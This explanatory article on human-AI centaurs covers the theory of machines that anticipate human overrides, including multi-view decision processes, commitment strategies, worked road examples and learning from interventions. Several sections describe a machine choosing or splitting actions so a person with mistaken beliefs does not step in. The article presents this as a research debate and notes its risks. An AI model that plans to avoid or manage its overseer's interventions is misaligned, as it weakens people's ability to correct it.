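# Human-AI centaurs: machines that plan around a person's likely interventions

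## What a human-AI centaur is and why overrides matter

A human-AI centaur is a person and a machine that share one task and act on the world as a single decision-maker. A passenger and a self-driving car make a centaur when the car picks the route and the passenger can take the wheel. A chess player and a chess program playing on the same side are also a centaur. An outsider sees only a single turn or move and can't tell which of them chose it. The difference matters within the pair because the person can usually override the machine, which means rejecting what it proposes and doing something else. Researchers disagree about what a machine should do when it expects an override.

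The word "centaur" reached AI research through chess but is older. In the mailing-list thread *centaur / reverse centaur* (2026), Garson O'Toole traced the half-man, half-machine centaur to a passage about a racing car and a stunt plane in a 1929 book by Booth Tarkington, and a "half-man, half-computer" centaur to a 1969 newspaper column. By December 2001, chess players were using the word for someone who plays with permitted computer help. Writers often credit former world champion Garry Kasparov with coining it, but participants in the thread could not confirm this. Kasparov called this kind of play "Advanced Chess". In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he describes the 1998 match in León, Spain, that started it. Each player had a PC running a chess program of their choice. The program caught tactical blunders, while the player worked on strategy and chose the move.

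Research on hybrid intelligence took up the idea. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, quotes a definition of hybrid intelligence that requires the human and the AI to get better results together than either could alone, and to keep learning from each other. A pair that did worse than its machine alone wouldn't qualify. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, use a less demanding definition. Their centaur is two agents, a person and a machine, acting as one. The machine can learn a model of how the person decides, and the centaur's rules never take an option away from the person.

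Other fields define centaurs differently. In management writing such as *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026), a centaur is an arrangement in which the human frames the problem, directs the work and keeps final authority. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, distinguishes centaurs from multi-agent systems, whose members coordinate but keep their own identities. A separate AI model, also named Centaur, predicts human choices after training on Psych-101, a large set of psychology experiments (*From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, 2026).

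### A car ride as a decision problem

Çelikok and colleagues use a car ride to show why a person might override a machine meant to help them. A passenger who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to go to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The passenger prefers the vegan meal and expects to resist the doughnut, but gives in to temptation near the shop, takes the wheel, stops, and regrets it afterwards.

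The standard model for a problem like this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- states (here, where the car is)
- actions (turn left, go straight)
- transition probabilities, which give the odds that an action in one state leads to each possible next state
- rewards, which put a number on how good each outcome is

"Markov" means that the odds depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward expected from following it from a given state onward.

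Most models discount rewards, meaning that later rewards count for less. Suppose the vegan meal is worth 10 and every step of delay multiplies that by 0.9. The short road takes four steps and is worth $10 \times 0.9^4 \approx 6.6$, while a six-step detour that avoids the doughnut shop is worth about 5.3, so a car that ignores the passenger takes the short road.

People don't seem to discount like that. In *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, Çelikok gives the example of someone who takes 10 dollars today over 20 tomorrow, yet prefers 20 dollars in 101 days to 10 in 100. Multiplying by a constant for each day can't produce both choices, because one day's delay always shrinks a sum by the same proportion. A hyperbolic discount, which multiplies a reward $t$ days away by $1/(1+\gamma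 t)$, can. With $\gamma = 2$, 20 dollars tomorrow feels like 6.7 today, which is less than 10. When both rewards are a hundred days further away, the 20 feels like about 0.10 and the 10 like about 0.05, so the person prefers the 20. The passenger's preference flips in the same way when the doughnut gets closer.

So the car and the passenger can agree about the map and the food and still disagree about the route. Each has a subjective model of the task, which may differ from the truth in its probabilities or rewards as well as its discounting.

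The car also can't observe everything. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, handles this by giving the decision-maker a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Suppose the car's belief is 60% that the restaurant is open, and it then checks a listing that is right 80% of the time. If the listing shows "open", Bayes' rule raises the belief to $0.48/(0.48+0.08)$, or about 86%. The car also can't observe how tempting the passenger finds a doughnut, but it can hold a belief about that and revise it based on whether the passenger takes the wheel.

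### Who gets the last word

How the pair divides control is partly a choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Four ways of dividing control recur in the literature.

**The machine proposes an action, and the person can override it.** The person sees the proposed action, which goes ahead unless they substitute another. The person has the advantage of moving second. The machine learns of an override only once it has happened, so it has to predict overrides when choosing an action. In the model of Çelikok and colleagues, the person incurs an override cost, which represents the effort of taking over and gives them a reason to let the machine act. The designer can separately penalize, or even reward, the machine for being overridden. A self-driving car might be penalized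 for forcing the passenger to take control, whereas an autopilot might be rewarded for safely provoking an override when the pilot's attention drifts.

**The machine advises and the person decides.** As in León, nothing happens until the person acts. The machine affects the world only when the person follows a recommendation, and the probability of that is called the adherence level.

**Control switches between the person and the machine.** Only one of them holds control at any instant, and a handover passes it to the other. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) and *Flip-Team* (2026) both study a cheap, consistent automatic controller that runs by itself under a human supervisor who can take over. A handover lasts until someone passes control back, whereas an override in the propose-and-override arrangement replaces only one action. Mirsky, Sreedharan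 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that calling in a human does little good if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to respond.

**Their inputs are blended.** A common method, according to *Flip Co-op* (2025), treats the person's joystick or steering input as a noisy estimate of what they intend and takes a weighted average of it and the robot's own command. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the weight as a coefficient $\alpha$, from 0 for full human control to 1 for full robot control:

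$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.25, a person who steers 20 degrees left while the machine steers 4 degrees right gets 14 degrees left. The person can override the machine only by steering harder. To get the 20 degrees they wanted, they have to steer 28 degrees left, or 92 if $\alpha$ is 0.75. If $\alpha$ is 1, they can't override the machine at all, however hard they steer.

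Real products mix these. A coding agent may submit a plan for approval, ask permission for individual commands, and let the user interrupt at any time.

### What people do when they step in

An intervention is any act by which the person blocks, replaces or takes over what the machine is doing, and an override is one kind. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded interventions by 20 people, who each did 20 web tasks with an AI agent that worked the browser and that they could pause or overrule. Ten of the tasks were the same for everyone, and each participant made up the other ten. On average, participants took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the shared tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 on the tasks they made up.

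Participants intervened for three kinds of reasons. Sometimes they corrected errors, such as the agent clicking the wrong element or repeating a useless action in a loop. Sometimes the agent had missed a preference, or the user had never stated it. For example, participants often didn't mention the brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent choosing another. And sometimes they took over a step the agent handled badly, like a captcha or a drop-down menu, or stopped it early because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

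What the machine can learn from an intervention depends on why the person made it. Changing the toothpaste reveals something about what the person wants, while someone who solves a captcha may have no objection to the plan. A machine that treated every intervention as a disagreement would draw the wrong conclusion from the captcha.

People also differ in what they do after stepping in. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four styles. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Takeover users intervened late and tended to keep control. Hands-on users intervened often and traded control back and forth, while collaborative users made short, early interventions and then gave control back. These groups are suggestive at most, since the researchers set the clustering method to find four and had data from only 20 people.

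Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they demand. The easiest is a pause, as when a driver halts automatic parking until a group of preschoolers has passed. At the second level, the driver takes the wheel, for example to keep the car off the soil around a tree. At the third, the person changes a setting or rule for the case at hand, such as how far from an obstacle the car must turn. At the fourth, the person experiments; a plant operator might raise an alarm threshold to see whether a pump is about to fail. Interventions at the fifth level affect future cases, and those at the sixth affect several connected processes at once, as when a household delays all its power-hungry appliances until the sun is out. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test them on users.

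All six interventions are temporary, which is how Herrmann distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. Some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant when cars cut in from a slip road, then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time, then turn it back on.

People sometimes steer an agent before it proposes any action they could reject. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) configured their agents before the first prompt and revised plans with them before work began. People also seem to push back more on plans than on commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of plans.

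Most of those commands were probably harmless, but approval is still weak evidence of agreement. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users may be more careful, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. Experience may also help. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often when something looked wrong.

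### How a small override cost can make things worse

In a toy example, a human-machine team can take one of three actions, A, B and C, with true values of 10, 8 and 6. The machine has the correct values, but the person believes they are 5, 7 and 8, which reverses the order. The machine proposes an action, and the person overrides it with C, their favourite, whenever the gain they perceive is larger than the override cost. Each override reduces the team's reward by that cost.

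If the machine proposes A, the person sees a gain of 8 − 5 = 3 from switching to C. If it proposes B, the perceived gain is 8 − 7 = 1. If it proposes C there is nothing to gain. The team's earnings follow:

| Override cost | Machine proposes A | Machine proposes B | Machine proposes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | person overrides: 6 | person overrides: 6 | person accepts: 6 |
| 2 | person overrides: 6 − 2 = 4 | person accepts: 8 | person accepts: 6 |
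| 4 | person accepts: 10 | person accepts: 8 | person accepts: 6 |

A machine that always proposes A, because A is best, earns 6, 4 and 10 at costs of 0, 2 and 4. A machine that foresees the override and picks the best entry in each row earns 6, 8 and 10.

At an override cost of 0, foresight makes no difference because the person will get C whatever the machine does. It makes no difference at a cost of 4 either, because the perceived gain of 3 no longer justifies the effort and A goes through. Foresight helps only at costs in between. At a cost of 2, the person still rejects A, so the always-A machine ends up with C and the team loses another 2 points to the override. But the same cost is enough to stop the person from overriding B. B is worth 2 points less than A, yet the machine with foresight finishes 4 points ahead of the always-A machine by choosing it. As the cost rises towards 3, the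 always-A machine's score falls towards 3, then jumps to 10 once the cost reaches the perceived gain.

Çelikok and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of the car ride. When the penalty for overriding was very low, the simulated passenger took the wheel whenever the two disagreed. When it was high, the car could take the short road past the doughnut shop. In between, the passenger rejected the short road but put up with the detour, and a car that had learned this got them to the vegan restaurant.

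The example assumes that the machine is right. Suppose instead that the person's numbers are right and the machine's are wrong. The machine with foresight behaves as before, and the team earns 8 when the cost is 0, then 7 and then 5 as the cost rises. Each increase makes it harder for the person to correct the machine's mistake.

### What to do about an expected override

Researchers differ on how a machine should treat an override it expects. Some would have it plan around the override, as the machine that proposes B does, using what it knows or can learn about the person's beliefs and trust. Researchers who work on advice would adjust each recommendation to how likely the person is to follow it, even if that means recommending something slightly worse. Those who study handovers treat a likely intervention as a reason for the machine to ask the person or give them control. Others would keep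 overrides out of the machine's plan entirely, so that it has no incentive to manage the person who is supposed to be able to stop it. Mirsky and colleagues similarly warn that an agent's pursuit of more autonomy should not replace respect for the limits its user has chosen.

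## The case for planning around overrides when the person's beliefs are known

Planning around overrides is easiest to defend when the person's beliefs are known to the machine. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) works out this case with the example of a driver who can take over from a self-driving car. The driver and the car share the goal of a quick, safe trip, but people tend to give rare events too much weight, so the driver overestimates the odds of an accident and takes the wheel when there is no need to. A car that accounts for this can drive in a way that the driver won't override.

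### Shared rewards, different odds

A multi-view decision process is an MDP with two decision-makers and two sets of transition probabilities. At each step the machine and the person see the same state $s_t$, each picks an action, and both receive the same reward $\rho(s_t)$, which lies between 0 and 1. They disagree about what happens next. The machine predicts the next state with a model $\mu_1$, which the framework takes to be true, and the person predicts it with $\mu_2$. If the machine follows policy $\pi_1$ and the person follows $\pi_2$, the total reward that each of them expects is

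$$u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho(s_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. So $u_1$ is what the pair will really earn on average, and $u_2$ is what the person thinks it will earn.

A person and a machine that want the same thing but hold different beliefs can conflict as much as if they had different goals. Someone who wrongly thinks a road leads to an accident avoids it just as firmly as someone who hates the road. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that they can rewrite any two-player stochastic game (an MDP with two players, each with their own rewards) as a multi-view decision process, where the players share the same rewards but disagree about what their actions will lead to.

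The paper models overrides with a c-intervention game, which can be built from an ordinary MDP. The machine chooses from the MDP's actions, and the person can choose any of the same actions or do nothing. If the person does nothing, the machine's action goes ahead. Any other choice replaces it, and the pair loses an override cost $c(s)$ from that step's reward. The machine and the person choose at the same time, so the person knows how likely the machine is to take each action but not which one it has picked. In the model of Çelikok and colleagues, by contrast, the person sees the machine's proposed action before choosing.

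### What the machine gains by committing

The machine moves first by committing to a whole policy, which the person sees and responds to. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the machine as leader and the person as follower. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) gives a standard example of why committing can benefit the leader. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell shows the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

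| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. A leader who can commit to Down gets 2, because the follower's best response is then Right. If the leader instead commits to a coin flip between Up and Down, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and the leader averages 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie by playing Right.

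In a multi-view decision process, the machine is the leader. The person's best response $\pi_2^B(\pi_1)$ maximizes $u_2$, the value according to the person's own beliefs. The machine looks for the $\pi_1$ that maximizes $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^B(\pi_1))$, the true value of its policy once the person has responded.

For example, suppose a car is approaching two forks. At the first, it can turn onto a side road or continue to the second, where it chooses between a fast road and a quiet one. The passenger is wrong about the odds on all three roads, and overriding carries a penalty of 3.

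| Road | True value | Value the passenger expects |
|---|---|---|
| Side road | 5 | 8 |
| Fast road | 10 | 4 |
| Quiet road | 9 | 6 |

If the car's policy is to take the fast road, the passenger expects 4 from sitting still and 8 − 3 = 5 from turning off, so they take the wheel at the first fork, and the pair actually earns 5 − 3 = 2. If the car commits to the quiet road, the passenger expects 6 and stays put, and the pair earns 9. If the car commits to taking the fast road on 40% of trips, the passenger expects 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2 from sitting still, which is more than 5, and the pair averages 9.4. At 50% the passenger becomes indifferent, so the most the car can get this way is just under 9.5.

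The commitment has to be real, though, because once the car has passed the first fork, it would do best to take the fast road every time. The passenger wouldn't stop it, because switching to the quiet road there would lose them 3 and, by their own estimate, gain them only 2. So the passenger needs some reason to believe that the car will stick to its policy, such as knowing that its software can't change during the trip. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists frozen weights as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment.

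### How much the machine loses by ignoring the disagreement

Dimitrakakis and colleagues compare three amounts that the pair might earn:

$$u_1(\bar\pi_1,\bar\pi_2)\;\ge\;u_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^B(\pi_1^*))\;\ge\;u_1(\bar\pi_1,\pi_2^B(\bar\pi_1))$$

The first is the jointly optimal value, which the pair would achieve if both planned with the true odds. The second is the best the machine can achieve with a person who acts on their own beliefs. The third is what a naive machine achieves by following its half of the jointly optimal plan as though the person also knew the true odds. In the example with the forks, these values are 10, just under 9.5, and 2. The second can't be lower than the third, because a machine that knows the person's beliefs can still follow the naive policy.

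It is harder to say how far apart the three values are. The paper's main tool for this is influence, which measures how much one party can change the odds of the next state by switching actions. Suppose speeding up raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 2%. The probability of an accident changes by 0.01 and so does the probability of no accident, so the machine's influence is 0.02, on a scale that goes up to 2. A driver who thinks accidents are 25 times as likely as they are sees the chance go from 25% to 50%, which makes the machine's perceived influence 0.5. Formally, the influence of party $i$ under model $\mu_j$ is

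$$I_{i,j}(s)=\max_{a_{-i}}\;\max_{a_i,\,a_i'}\;\lVert\mu_j(\cdot\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})-\mu_j(\cdot\mid s,a_i',a_{-i})\rVert_1$$

where $a_{-i}$ is the other party's action. The distance between two policies is then the difference in their action probabilities, multiplied by influence, at the state where this product is largest. If a party changes its policy by a distance $D$ while the other's stays fixed, the pair's value changes by at most $\gamma D/(1-\gamma)^2$.

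The loss from being naive has a similar limit. In the version in the conference proceedings, Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that the naive machine falls short of the jointly optimal value by at most

$$\frac{2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where the norm is the largest disagreement about the next state anywhere in the task. (The authors' own copy has $2\gamma$ instead of 2, which makes little difference here.) Their simulations use a discount of 0.95, at which the formula multiplies the disagreement by 800. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the pair can't earn more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total. So the bound rules nothing out unless the disagreement is below 0.025, or 1.25 percentage points of probability. A driver who puts a 1% risk at 2.3% is already past that. For one who puts it at 25%, the formula allows a loss of 384 out of a possible 20.

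A second bound ignores beliefs that don't affect behaviour. It multiplies by 380 the distance between the person's actual response and the response that would best serve the machine's objective. If the person has odd beliefs but still responds that way, the bound is zero. Otherwise it is still loose. If the person is certain to do the wrong thing in one state where their influence is 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 76.

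In the NIPS reviews of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), one reviewer had no sense of how tight these quantities were, and another couldn't tell whether the bounds were more than trivial. The bounds are mostly trivial at a discount factor of 0.95, but they are more informative for short tasks. At a discount factor of 0.5, the multiplier is 8 and the pair can earn at most 2, so the first bound is informative for disagreements up to 0.25.

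### When knowing the person's beliefs pays

A machine that knows the person's beliefs does at least as well as a naive one, but it may do no better. Dimitrakakis and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a gain. If the person's response to the naive policy $\bar\pi_1$ stayed fixed, the machine could gain some amount $\Delta$ by switching to a better policy $\hat\pi_1$. But the person sees the switch and may respond differently, so the machine mixes only a little of $\hat\pi_1$ into $\bar\pi_1$, stopping before the person's response changes.

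How far it can go depends on two things. One is $\delta$, the margin by which the person prefers their current response to the next best. The other is how large the switch looks to them. If $D_1$ is the real distance between $\bar\pi_1$ and $\hat\pi_1$, and $D_2$ is the distance as the person perceives it, the machine gains at least

$$\Delta-\frac{\gamma D_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\delta}{2}\cdot\frac{D_1}{D_2}$$

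The first two terms never sum to more than zero, because the limit on how fast value can change with policy applies to $\Delta$ too. The guarantee therefore depends on the last term, which is large when the machine can change a lot while seeming to change little. For instance, if $\Delta$ and $\delta$ are both 1, $D_1$ is 0.01 and the discount is 0.95, the expression is positive only when the real change is more than 5.6 times the perceived one.

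The driver in the paper's own example overestimates accident risks 25-fold, and so also overestimates the machine's influence on them 25-fold. This makes $D_1/D_2$ equal to 1/25, so the last term contributes just 0.02, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine gains anything with this driver. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so the machine may still gain a good deal, as it does with the forks.

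### Why the best plan is hard to find

In an ordinary MDP, there is always a single policy that is best from every state and depends only on the current state. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that this can fail when the machine has to commit, using a case in which the best policy depends on the states the pair has already visited. The car at the forks has a similar problem. The best policy from the second fork is always to take the fast road, but the best policy from the first fork is to take the quiet road at least half the time, because otherwise the passenger turns off, so no policy is best from both. The person's action now depends on what the machine has committed to do later, so the current state no longer contains everything the planner needs.

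Finding the best commitment is also NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Letchford and colleagues proved this for stochastic games, and any stochastic game can be translated into a multi-view process. One of their proofs uses the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pick the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. In their version, each item is something the leader can make the follower accept, which raises the leader's payoff by the item's value and lowers the follower's payoff by its weight. The follower sees the whole commitment and quits at the start if the total weight is too high, so the leader has to solve the knapsack problem to find its best commitment. A car planning a long trip has much the same difficulty, because it can make some turns that the driver dislikes, but not so many that the driver would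 rather take over from the beginning.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues settle for an approximation called backward induction. The algorithm starts at the last time step and works back to the first. At each state it already has both parties' values for every possible next state. It then goes through the person's possible responses one at a time and solves a linear program for each, which means maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. For a response $a_2$ the program is

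$$\max_{\pi_1}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,Q_2(s,a_1,a_2)\ge\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,Q_2(s,a_1,\hat a_2)\quad\text{for every }\hat a_2$$

Here $Q_1$ is the true value of a pair of actions, including what comes after, and $Q_2$ is the value the person expects. The program finds the machine's action probabilities with the highest true value among those that make $a_2$ the person's preferred response. The machine solves one program for each of the person's actions and keeps the best solution. If the machine has five actions and the person has six, it solves six programs for every state at every step.

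At the second fork, the algorithm chooses the fast road, which is actually worth 10 but which the passenger believes is worth 4. It then works back to the first fork, where the passenger will take the wheel unless the car's probability $p$ of carrying on satisfies $4p+8(1-p)\ge 5$, or $p\le 0.75$. The car therefore carries on three times out of four and otherwise takes the side road, for an average of 8.75. That is far better than the naive plan's 2, but less than the 9.5 the car could approach by committing to take the quiet road half the time. Backward induction misses that option because it fixes the choice at the second fork before considering how it affects the passenger's decision at the first.

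One of the NIPS reviewers questioned this. The earlier work that the algorithm builds on covered only zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the reviewer asked how the method could carry over to other games. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues later proved in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) that backward induction can miss the best commitment even when it uses the follower's correct long-term values. They tested backward induction on the centipede game, in which two players take turns to grab a growing pot or pass. Over six steps, it earned the leader 1, while their own method, which keeps track of every response the follower might have made until the leader's policy is complete, earned 4.67. The two methods tied in games where the players' interests fully matched or fully clashed. But their method can be slow. It took 209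 seconds on one six-step problem, against 0.09 for backward induction, and the 2017 simulations ran for 100 steps.

### The highway and food-and-shelter simulations

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested their algorithm on two simulated tasks with simulated people. In the first, a car drives down a highway whose faster lanes are riskier. The person overestimates the risk of an accident and wants a slower lane than is best. In the second, the person and the machine move around a 5 × 5 grid, collecting food that appears at random in the top row and maintaining a shelter that may collapse if neglected. The person misjudges the odds of how moves turn out and thinks diagonal moves are especially unreliable.

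They compared six set-ups:

| Name | What the person believes | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | The truth | Plans with the truth |
| PURE | Wrong odds | Plans around the person's beliefs, without randomizing |
| MIXED | Wrong odds | Plans around the person's beliefs and may randomize |
| STAT | Wrong odds | Takes the best single-step rule from PURE's first 25 steps and uses it throughout |
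| NAIVE | Wrong odds | Assumes that the person's model is correct |
| HUMAN | Wrong odds | Acts on the person's wrong odds too |

The definition of NAIVE is ambiguous. The results make sense only if the NAIVE machine plans with the true odds and assumes the person knows them too. If it took the person's model to be correct and adopted it, it would be the same as HUMAN, which is equivalent to giving the person full control with no penalty for overrides.

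PURE, MIXED and STAT all did much better than NAIVE and HUMAN. MIXED was slightly ahead of the other two, so randomizing helped a little. PURE and STAT were close, which suggests that the best policy usually converged on one rule, even though the theory doesn't guarantee it. All three got closer to OPT as the person's errors shrank and as the penalty for overriding rose, since the person then left the machine alone.

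When the override cost was low, NAIVE did worse than HUMAN. The NAIVE machine kept trying to do the right thing, and the person kept overriding it. The pair ended up with the person's choice anyway and incurred the override cost, while in HUMAN the machine made that choice itself, so no override was needed. Similarly, in the A, B, C example with an override cost of 2, giving in and proposing C works better than insisting on A. MPI-SWS's *Research Spotlight*, from the Max Planck institute where one of the paper's authors works, concludes that making one partner more accurate can leave the pair worse off unless that partner also allows for the other's mistakes. This is probably the best argument for planning around overrides.

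The simulations are weak evidence. The machine had the person's exact beliefs, and the simulated person responded to them perfectly. In the highway task, a single setting controlled both the override cost and the penalty for driving slowly, so the cost curves for that task don't show the effect of either one alone. The food-and-shelter task did vary the override cost by itself. One reviewer called the experiments "cursory", and another wanted tests on real-world data.

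### Where the assumptions might fail

The case for planning around overrides assumes that the machine's model, $\mu_1$, is right. If the person is right instead, the override cost makes the machine's mistakes harder to correct, as in the A, B, C example. A machine using a multi-view decision process also can't learn about those mistakes from the person. Because $\mu_1$ is fixed and assumed to be true, an override is evidence only of what the person believes about the road. That's reasonable for a driver with a known bias about rare events, but much less so for one who has seen something the car's sensors missed.

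The argument assumes that the person knows the machine's whole policy, but nobody reads a car's policy before getting in. Dimitrakakis and colleagues defend the assumption as the end point of a process in which the person gets used to the machine and gradually settles on a best response. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers who have seen only a limited number of the leader's past moves, and finds that committing to a mixture can then lose much of its value. The best mixture leaves the follower almost indifferent between responses, so a small error in their estimate of the mixture can change which one they choose.

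Suppose the car at the forks takes the fast road on 40% of trips, and each passenger judges it by ten earlier rides. About 17% of passengers will have seen it take the fast road at least six times and will take the wheel. That lowers the average from 9.4 to about 8.2, less than the 9 the car would get by always taking the quiet road. In practice, a predictable machine may therefore do better than a randomized one, and MIXED's small advantage over PURE might disappear with real drivers.

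Çelikok and colleagues drop the assumption. The person in their simulations sees one action at a time and optimistically expects the machine to agree with them from the next step on. A passenger like this would let the car past the first fork because they would expect it to take the quiet road. The car could then take the fast road and earn the full 10, more than it could earn with any passenger who knew its policy.

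This case assumes that the person doesn't change, but a real driver may get used to the car or lose patience with it. MPI-SWS describes follow-up work in which the machine adapts to a partner whose behaviour shifts over time. The researchers could guarantee good joint performance as long as the partner didn't change abruptly. Without that condition, the same guarantee would require solving a computationally intractable problem.

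This case assumes that the machine knows what the person believes. The car at the forks relies on the passenger expecting 6 from the quiet road. If the passenger actually expects 4.9, they take the wheel and the pair earns 2, when the car could have taken the side road itself and earned 5. However, an earlier preprint by a partly different group, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), reported experiments in which the machine was useful even when its beliefs about the person were inaccurate. How much inaccuracy a machine can tolerate presumably depends on how close its plan comes to provoking an override, and a plan that gets the most possible value comes very close.

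Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, later tried helpers that don't start with a model of one particular person. *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments* (2021) reports that helpers trained for two-player games such as Space Invaders worked well with both human and artificial partners, including ones they had not met in training.

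## Learning what a person believes from when they override

A car can learn what its passenger believes by proposing an action and observing whether the passenger allows it. Çelikok and colleagues build their centaur model on this idea. Unlike the machine in a multi-view decision process, theirs doesn't commit to a policy in advance and is not given the person's beliefs or override cost at the start.

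The machine proposes one action at a time, and the person either lets it go ahead or overrides it. An override costs the person $c_h$ and the machine $c_m$. The person's cost determines how much disagreement they will put up with, and the machine's cost determines how much reward it will give up to avoid an override.

The person's response depends partly on what they expect the machine to do next, so the machine needs a model of how the person models it. In principle, it could also model what the person thinks about that, and so on forever. Çelikok and colleagues stop this regress early by assuming the person has a very simple view of the machine.

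### The override rule

This is the optimistic person described earlier, who expects the machine to agree with them from the next step on. Çelikok and colleagues call them a machine-optimistic human. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the person expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following their own best policy, according to their own odds, rewards and discounting. Let $V(s)$ be the largest $Q(s,a)$ over all actions $a$, which is the value of their favourite action.

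If the person allows the proposal $a_m$, they expect to get $Q(s,a_m)$, because they count on the machine to do the right thing afterwards. If they override it with some action $a$, they expect $Q(s,a)-c_h$. When the cost is the same for every action, the best replacement is their favourite action, which gives them $V(s)-c_h$. So they override exactly when

$$V(s)-Q(s,a_m)>c_h$$

The person overrides when the value they think they would lose by allowing the proposal is more than the cost of overriding it. If they can't see the full state, the same rule applies with their belief about the state in place of $s$. The cost can vary between actions, as long as this never changes which replacement is best.

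The rule explains why an optimistic passenger lets the car past both forks in the earlier example. At each fork they see a loss of 2, less than the override cost of 3. The car gets them to accept a trip in two parts that they would have refused as a whole. This is useful if the car is right about the fast road, but a car that was wrong could lead its passenger somewhere bad in the same way. Real passengers would presumably lose their optimism after a few trips like this. Çelikok and colleagues leave the case of people who adapt to the machine for future work.

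### What the machine learns from each response

Whether a person overrides a proposal shows whether their perceived loss was larger than their override cost. The machine never observes either number, so it keeps a belief about what kind of person they are.

Suppose a car is choosing between the short road past the doughnut shop and a detour, and assigns equal probability to four kinds of passenger. The middle columns show what each passenger thinks they would lose by not overriding the car.

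| Passenger | Loss from driving past the shop | Loss from the detour | Override cost | What they override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0 | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| Tempted and quick to override | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Both routes |
| Tempted and reluctant to override | 3 | 1 | 2 | The short road |
| Tempted and very reluctant | 3 | 1 | 4 | Nothing |

The car tries the short road. If the passenger takes the wheel near the shop, they must be either the quick or the reluctant kind, and the car's belief in each rises from 25% to 50%. If the passenger then puts up with the detour on the next trip, the car's belief that they are the reluctant kind rises to 100%.

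If the passenger allows the short road, they could be patient or very reluctant to override the car. The car can't tell these two passengers apart by taking either route, but it doesn't have to, because it can take the short road with both. Çelikok and colleagues say that such people belong to the same behavioural equivalence class. The distinction would still matter to anyone who wanted to know whether the passenger was happy, because the patient passenger agrees with the car, while the reluctant one disagrees but doesn't stop it.

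Proposing the short road risks an override, but the risk is worthwhile if the car can use what it learns on enough later trips. Suppose reaching the vegan restaurant is worth 10 by the short road and 8 by the detour, a doughnut is worth 2, and the override costs are small enough to ignore. On a single trip, proposing the short road earns 6 on average and the detour earns 6.5, so the car should take the detour. Over ten trips, always taking the detour earns 65 on average, while trying the short road first and adapting to the person's response earns 73.5.

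### Searching over possible passengers

A Bayes-adaptive POMDP builds this reasoning into the planning problem by treating the unknown parts of the model (here, the person's subjective model of the task and their override cost) as part of the hidden state. The machine then has a belief about the person as well as about the world. Its best policy takes into account that a proposal made now will improve its belief later, so it doesn't need a separate rule for when to experiment.

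Solving such a problem exactly is infeasible because the person might have any of infinitely many subjective models. Çelikok and colleagues replace these with a sample of one or two thousand candidate people, called particles. Before the first trip, the machine computes how each candidate would respond to every proposal in every state. A sample can be good enough because a finite task allows only finitely many override patterns, so many candidates behave identically.

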